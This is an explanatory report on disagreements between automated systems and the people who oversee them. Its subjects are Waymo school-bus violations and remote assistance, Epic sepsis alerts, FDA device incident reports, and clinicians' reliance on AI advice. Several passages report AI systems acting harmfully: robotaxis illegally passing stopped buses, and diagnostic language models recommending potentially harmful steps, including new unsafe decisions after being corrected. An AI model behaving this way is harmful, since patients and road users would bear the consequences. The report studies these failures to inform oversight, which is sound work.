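The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes further violations in December and January, and another on 25 March 2026, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

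In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Those incidents don't establish that the update failed, since it could have stopped cars from putting the bus's progress ahead of its stop signals without preventing a worker's mistaken "No".

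To tell the two causes apart, investigators need to know which cars asked for help and what answer they got. On 3 December, before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for its criteria for letting a car pass a stopped bus, an explanation of the role of remote assistance, and video of any help that workers gave (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). No public count yet separates violations that followed a worker's answer from those the software committed alone. NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

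Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, partly because schools close for the summer and because citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta rely on witnesses.

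It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars did better than people around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record up to then was perhaps ten times worse than people's. People often break this law, and they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars have encountered, which NHTSA has also requested.

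### The companies' case and the Senate inquiry

The companies argue that remote workers resolve unusual situations that would otherwise leave a car stuck in traffic, and that the cars can stay safe without them. Waymo also cites its overall record over 127 million miles, with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) considers the real issue to be whether the car and the remote worker are acceptably safe in combination. Waymo's record bears on that question because it includes the effects of the workers' help and mistakes. But crash totals can't show whether workers give good answers about school buses, because most violations end without a collision.

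Senator Edward J. Markey's staff were more critical in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on the seven companies' letters and follow-up correspondence. They objected that about half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. They also found that average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with no federal standard for what is acceptable. Research has suggested that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

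None of this explains the mistake in Austin very well. The worker was in Michigan and presumably had a US licence. Waymo puts the typical delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds, which matters little when a bus is stopped with its signals on. Even under a rule requiring American workers and faster connections, a worker could give the same wrong answer to the same question, and the car could act on it.

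Every company in the Senate report gave assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. Every company also refused to disclose how often its workers intervene. Waymo called that figure a trade secret and said that requests per mile were falling. It also withheld its answer about incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, calling it confidential business information.

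Without the number of requests, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate or estimate how many mistakes a growing fleet will produce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If they answered 99.9% of questions correctly, they would give 100 wrong answers a week at 100,000 questions, but one at 1,000. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), he is also drafting a law that would set standards for remote workers and require companies to report on their use.

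## How diagnostic systems and clinicians reach different findings

Clinicians often have more time than drivers to settle a disagreement with a machine. Uber's software first detected the pedestrian in Tempe less than six seconds before the crash, whereas a doctor who doubts a program's finding can often examine the patient again, order another test or wait for a biopsy. A doctor and a program can disagree even if neither has misread anything, because they may have different information, use different definitions of the disease, or require different amounts of evidence before acting.

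Hospital alerts for sepsis illustrate all of these causes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many other illnesses cause similar signs, so even experienced clinicians can be unsure whether a patient has sepsis.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

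The researchers also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model scored 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. According to TechTarget, Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

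### Different information about the same patient

A program that reads chest X-rays may have only the image, while the radiologist also has the referral note, earlier scans and perhaps a conversation with the patient's doctor. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, include "informational overlap" among eight dimensions for describing how people and machines make decisions together. Even when the program and the radiologist have the same information, they can use different parts of the image, as the experiment with blurred mammograms showed.

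Epic's current sepsis model uses items from the patient's electronic record such as age, laboratory results, vital signs, medications and nursing assessments. It doesn't use doctors' free-text notes, which may contain the only mention that a patient has become confused. But it rechecks every patient in the hospital four times an hour, which no doctor can do.

The patient record also reflects what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and a model that uses those orders can predict sepsis accurately without giving the doctor any new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this problem in an evaluation of the original Epic model on 77,000 hospitalised adults. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*,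 cite an analysis in which that model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, once researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment began. The model had agreed with doctors partly because it used data that reflected their own suspicions.

### Different definitions of the disease

One of the Michigan researchers did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," the researcher said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

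To measure how much the definition of sepsis matters, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the Epic model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with three established definitions. All three require signs of organ damage. Sepsis-3 also requires a suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from orders for cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1 also requires general signs of inflammation, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition also requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

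| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alerts at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

At least 3,466 visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. If the model flags one of these patients and the doctor applies SEP-1, they disagree about the diagnosis even if they agree on every measurement. Retraining the model to read the record more accurately would not resolve the disagreement.

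### When the reference standard is uncertain

These definitions also depend partly on what clinicians do. Suppose the model flags a patient, the doctor disagrees, and nobody orders cultures or antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, the alert will count as false even if the model was right. If the alert instead persuades the doctor to order both, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct.

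Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched to the updated model, which suggests that the updated model's alerts had not altered the labels much. But those hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model, so the earlier rates could contain the same distortion. Dutta and colleagues avoided this distortion by hiding the scores from clinicians, although patients with untreated sepsis could still count as healthy.

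Uncertainty remains even when experts judge each case. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors by diagnostic AI systems. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. However, judging harm may be harder than deciding whether a scan contains a tumour.

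Images can be ambiguous too. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, points out that experts may draw different plausible outlines around the same lesion even on a good scan. Zhu distinguishes this from errors caused by an unfamiliar scanner, because engineers can adapt a program to new equipment but cannot train it to find a single correct outline when experts don't agree on one. In such cases, a program that reports several plausible outlines represents the evidence more accurately than a program that reports only one.

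### Thresholds and unfamiliar patients

Two hospitals can use the same kind of model and get different alerts for similar patients. Wong and colleagues studied the revised Epic model at four US health systems and found the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases in each. This threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the same score may represent different risks.

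Clinicians have thresholds too, though they seldom state them as numbers. A doctor may accept that a patient has a 15% chance of sepsis and still decide against antibiotics because they have side effects. When a doctor overrides an alert for this reason, the disagreement is only about how much risk justifies treatment, although it appears to be about the diagnosis.

A model can also lose accuracy when its patients differ from those in its training data. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Such patients often have abnormal test results for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to detect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs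 from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the model.

A sepsis model can still perform well outside the health system where it was developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system in four emergency departments outside that system, and its AUROC stayed between 0.906 and 0.960. But emergency departments may be a favourable setting. Dutta and colleagues found that the revised Epic model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are already very ill.

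### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, most of the program's flags were false because few patients had cancer, and the same happens with sepsis. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

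At MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system in Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits analysed, and the revised Epic model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. Out of 10,000 visits, about 180 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them. It would also flag 4% of the other 9,820, or about 393. Only 108 of the 501 alerts, or 22%, would be correct. The published figure is 20%, and the difference comes from rounding.

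A doctor who dismissed every sepsis alert at MetroHealth would be right about four times out of five, but would wrongly dismiss the alerts for all 108 patients whose sepsis the model had detected. The model classifies about 95% of visits correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly without detecting any sepsis.

For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model would have to flag only 1.1% of patients without sepsis instead of 4%. If it were used on a higher-risk group in which 20% of patients had sepsis, and the error rates stayed the same, 79% of alerts would be correct. Error rates usually get worse in such groups because sicker patients are harder to tell apart, but the higher prevalence can outweigh this. The AUROC was lower at Oregon Health & Science University than at MetroHealth (0.85 against 0.92), but 26% of the university's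 alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

Clinicians face an even greater burden if they need to know when sepsis will develop. Wong and colleagues estimated that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

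### The revised sepsis model

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own records, and it no longer relies on antibiotic orders in the way that undermined the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of which met their criteria for sepsis. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

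The improvement largely remained, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture. In the cases it detected, the model's median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop in AUROC in one comparison, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

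The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Neither study measured whether the revised model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

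### Reports of harm from AI-enabled devices

Evidence about many other devices comes from incident reports to the FDA, which seldom establish what caused an injury. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes reports about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, mostly after TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for an instrument.

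Two patients who had strokes are suing. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. If so, the surgeon and the system agreed on a false position, so he had no discrepancy to notice. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. The rise in reports does not show whether TruDi caused injuries, because it may partly reflect more operations or several reports of one event.

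Other cases are closer to ordinary diagnostic disagreements. A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, attached the wrong labels to fetal body parts. The report mentioned no harm, and the manufacturer said it indicated no safety problem. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one such event. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with how data were displayed. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

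In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether a health professional had filed them. The FDA database lists two of the events as deaths, but neither report linked the death to the device.

A later test can reveal that a diagnostic result was wrong without showing whether the software or a person caused the error. According to an injury report, a patient received a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan revealed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

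Some errors don't look like malfunctions. A program that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may still be well calibrated. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance when only 30 are ill. Someone could notice this fault only by comparing results across patients.

A missed diagnosis is harder to investigate than the Tempe crash, for which investigators had a second-by-second record and a clear moment of injury. The harm from a missed diagnosis may develop over months, in someone who was already ill, after several clinicians have made their own decisions. The relevant reports are also difficult to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes how researchers had to screen incidents by hand because the standard device categories have no codes for AI.

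Recalls are easier to count, but they don't isolate failures of AI either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024. Twenty-nine of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, so a recall could concern a physical part. The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the recalled devices, involved how people used them. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, though this does not prove that the studies prevented recalls. Reuters cites another analysis that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, but it used a different counting method, so the totals are not comparable.

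### Correct diagnoses reached through unsafe decisions

Tests of diagnostic language models often supply a complete case description and score only the final diagnosis. In a hospital, evidence arrives over days, and clinicians have to act before they have all of it. A model can therefore reach the same final diagnosis as the doctors after recommending something dangerous earlier in the case.

Chen and colleagues audited these intermediate decisions in November 2026. They replayed 300 cases in stages: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 written cases from the ASCENT benchmark. At each stage, the AI system had only the evidence available at that point and had to recommend what to do next. The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese admissions and four on the other cases. A language model rated every decision, and clinicians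 rated a sample to correct the model's results.

Among the Chinese cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm if followed. The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those included a potentially harmful decision. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action, such as a time-critical treatment.

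These figures depend heavily on who judges harm. The language model rated 50% of all decisions potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' ratings. The Chinese admissions also averaged nearly five decision points each, which gave the systems several chances to make a mistake. The audit did not test doctors on the same cases, so it cannot show whether they would have made fewer dangerous decisions.

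Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a system's decision. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed the original error in 24.8% of cases, while explaining the problem and the correct action fixed it in 73.6%. But after an explanation, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% when it was told only to reconsider. The researchers suggest that systems may keep following a correction after new evidence has made it out of date. A clinician who corrects a model therefore has to check its later advice too.

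### How much clinicians' and models' errors overlap

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) argues that before adopting a language model, hospitals should measure how much its errors overlap with clinicians', because a second opinion helps most when its errors differ from the first reader's. The paper proposes recording the clinician's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then sorting cases by whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was wrong.

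Their example uses 1,000 invented cases. The clinician alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The 15 shared errors in the example are about 2.1 times the number expected under independence.

Amoei and colleagues conclude that the hospital cannot count on independent errors. But the overlap in errors is small. The error consistency formula gives a κ of about 0.10, and the model is right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors. The proposed limit on shared errors, 1.2 times the number expected by chance, is also very hard to test. With 1,000 cases, even a model and clinician with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of the time.

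The paper contains no new measurements, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for its own clinicians and a language model. The studies they cite have mixed results. On 2,133 written cases, models' errors were more similar to one another than to doctors' errors. In breast screening, however, cancers that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

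Diagnoses can also overlap more when the model answers after the clinician. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. If a doctor tells a chatbot the suspected diagnosis before asking for its opinion, the chatbot's agreement may therefore add little evidence.

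## What clinicians do when the system contradicts them

A program that is right in most of the cases a clinician gets wrong helps only if the clinician accepts its advice in those cases and rejects it when the program is wrong. To test whether clinicians do this, researchers record a clinician's first judgement, show the clinician the system's advice, and allow a revision.

### Four outcomes and two rates

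When the advice contradicts the first judgement and one of them is right, the clinician can do any of the following:

- switch rightly, giving up a wrong judgement for correct advice
- hold wrongly, keeping a wrong judgement despite correct advice
- hold rightly, keeping a right judgement despite wrong advice
- switch wrongly, giving up a right judgement for wrong advice

Two rates summarise these outcomes. The adoption rate, which researchers call relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which the clinician switched, among those where the clinician was wrong and the advice was correct. The resistance rate, or relative self-reliance, is the share in which the clinician did not switch, among cases where the clinician was right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A clinician who always follows the system has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%. Terms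 vary, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists three names just for rejecting correct advice.

Two experiments in dermatology produced very different rates. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The dermatologists then saw AI advice, which the researchers had made wrong for five lesions, and could revise their ratings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The study's system, CORA, is a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answers.

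| Outcome | First judgement | Advice | Skin lesions | Written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly switching | Wrong | Right | 139 | 110 |
| Wrongly holding | Wrong | Right | 1,245 | 61 |
| Rightly holding | Right | Wrong | 487 | 31 |
| Wrongly switching | Right | Wrong | 82 | 17 |
| **Adoption rate** | | | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| **Resistance rate** | | | 487 of 569 (86%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

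The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%, though they would have scored 79% by copying the AI every time. The scoring slightly overstates how often they stuck with a wrong answer, because answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved part of the way towards correct advice could still count as not having moved.

The physicians using CORA improved their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 17 of these cases, CORA had given wrong advice, and in the other six, its advice had matched the physician's original answer.

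Accuracy can hide both faults because it depends on how many more right switches than wrong ones clinicians make. Suppose two hospitals each use a program on 1,000 cases. In 60 of them the clinician is wrong and the program is right, and in 40 the reverse is true. Clinicians at the first hospital switch to the program's answer in 12 of the 60 cases and two of the 40. At the second, they switch in 42 of the 60 and 32 of the 40. Each hospital has a net gain of ten correct answers, which raises accuracy by one percentage point. But clinicians at the first hospital ignore most of the useful advice, while those at the second give up four-fifths of the right answers that the program contradicts. Encouraging clinicians to trust the program more might help at the first hospital but would be dangerous at the second.

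### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers often plant errors in the advice, because an accurate system makes too few mistakes to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

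Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so these drops probably overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone. The results still show that many specialists accepted a wrong category for an image they could see themselves.

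Another 2023 study, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model by letting them notice when it was using the wrong part of an image. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

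Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. No group worked without the model, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

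Studies that plant errors also show them far more often than a good system would make them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, and 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. A system that errs this rarely is much safer for patients, even if its users are no better at resisting its errors. However, users may also become less watchful when errors are rare, as viewers of road videos did when hazards were rare.

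### When clinicians give correct advice too little weight

Clinicians also leave much useful advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, *AI Consilium* reports, physicians did improve, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination did not automatically beat the AI alone.

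Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists weigh an AI's prediction against their own reading. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

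The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, because the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

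log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1). The radiologists gave close to full weight to their own assessment but too little to the AI's evidence (b below 1), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

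Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's output is six times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The odds should rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. With b = 0.5, the radiologist multiplies by the square root of six instead and arrives at 38%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If the radiologist in the example has already taken account of the shadow that the AI responded to, the prediction adds less and might only double the odds, giving a probability of 33%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap counts the same shadow twice. In the model, this double counting can make AI assistance harmful, which underweighting alone would never do.

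Open distrust doesn't seem to explain the underweighting, since only 16% of the radiologists who answered a later survey thought the AI was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found similar neglect in a separate experiment, and signs that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate.

### Disagreement in routine hospital work

Clinicians may change these habits as they gain experience with a real system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one US hospital system as it introduced a program that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive flags in the first year and 12% in the second. When the program found no clot, they overruled it 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

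Rejections may have fallen because radiologists had learned how good the program was or because they had stopped checking it carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which. The records contain each radiologist's final diagnosis but not what they would have concluded alone, so nobody can calculate the adoption and resistance rates.

When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the program did not flag, the radiologist and the program agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been mistaken, or treatment may have cleared a real clot, so the follow-up scans do not establish who was right either. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same after the program came into use, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about individual disagreements.

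### Alert fatigue

Clinicians reject alerts in patient records much more often than those radiologists rejected flags. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that Phansalkar and colleagues found clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Excessive alerts cause a loss of attention usually called "alert fatigue". *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss important warnings. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one hospital clinician said of a sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

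A high override rate does not prove fatigue, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or the patient is a known exception. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that researchers have nonetheless often inferred fatigue from overrides.

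Clinicians at one academic medical centre received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. That left about four alerts per admission worth acting on. A clinician who overrode 92% of the alerts might have acted on exactly those four, or might have dismissed alerts indiscriminately and missed nearly all of them. The override rate would be the same in both cases, so to measure fatigue, a hospital would need to know how many of the important alerts its clinicians dismissed.

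The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut alerts by 75%, to 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all the important alerts, about a third of those remaining would deserve attention, and clinicians would have much better reason to read them.

### Experience, confidence and workload

Inexperienced clinicians are generally easier to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings and is therefore rough, but Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in mammography.

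More experienced dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues resisted wrong advice slightly better but also adopted less of the correct advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found no consistent pattern in who benefits most. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two.

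The confidence a system displays can help or mislead clinicians. In one study in that review, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall when they saw the AI's level of certainty, but they did worse when that level was high. By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study benefited from the AI's confident predictions that disease was absent. These findings are compatible if some systems display well-calibrated probabilities and others do not.

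There is less evidence on workload. Ancker and colleagues, cited in the review of shared decision support, found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per visit. At the hospitals that introduced the embolism program, the number of embolism scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while rejections fell. Radiologists may have deferred more because they were busier, but they had also gained experience with the program.

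Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the program's alerts, apparently to inspect them, agreed with 91% of its positive flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who did so for 8% of alerts and among those who did so for 45%. Radiologists can therefore reject a flag after checking it carefully or after hardly looking at it.

### Fear of blame for ignoring a correct flag

A radiologist who wrongly rejects an AI system's flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment where more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the two invented cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

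| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
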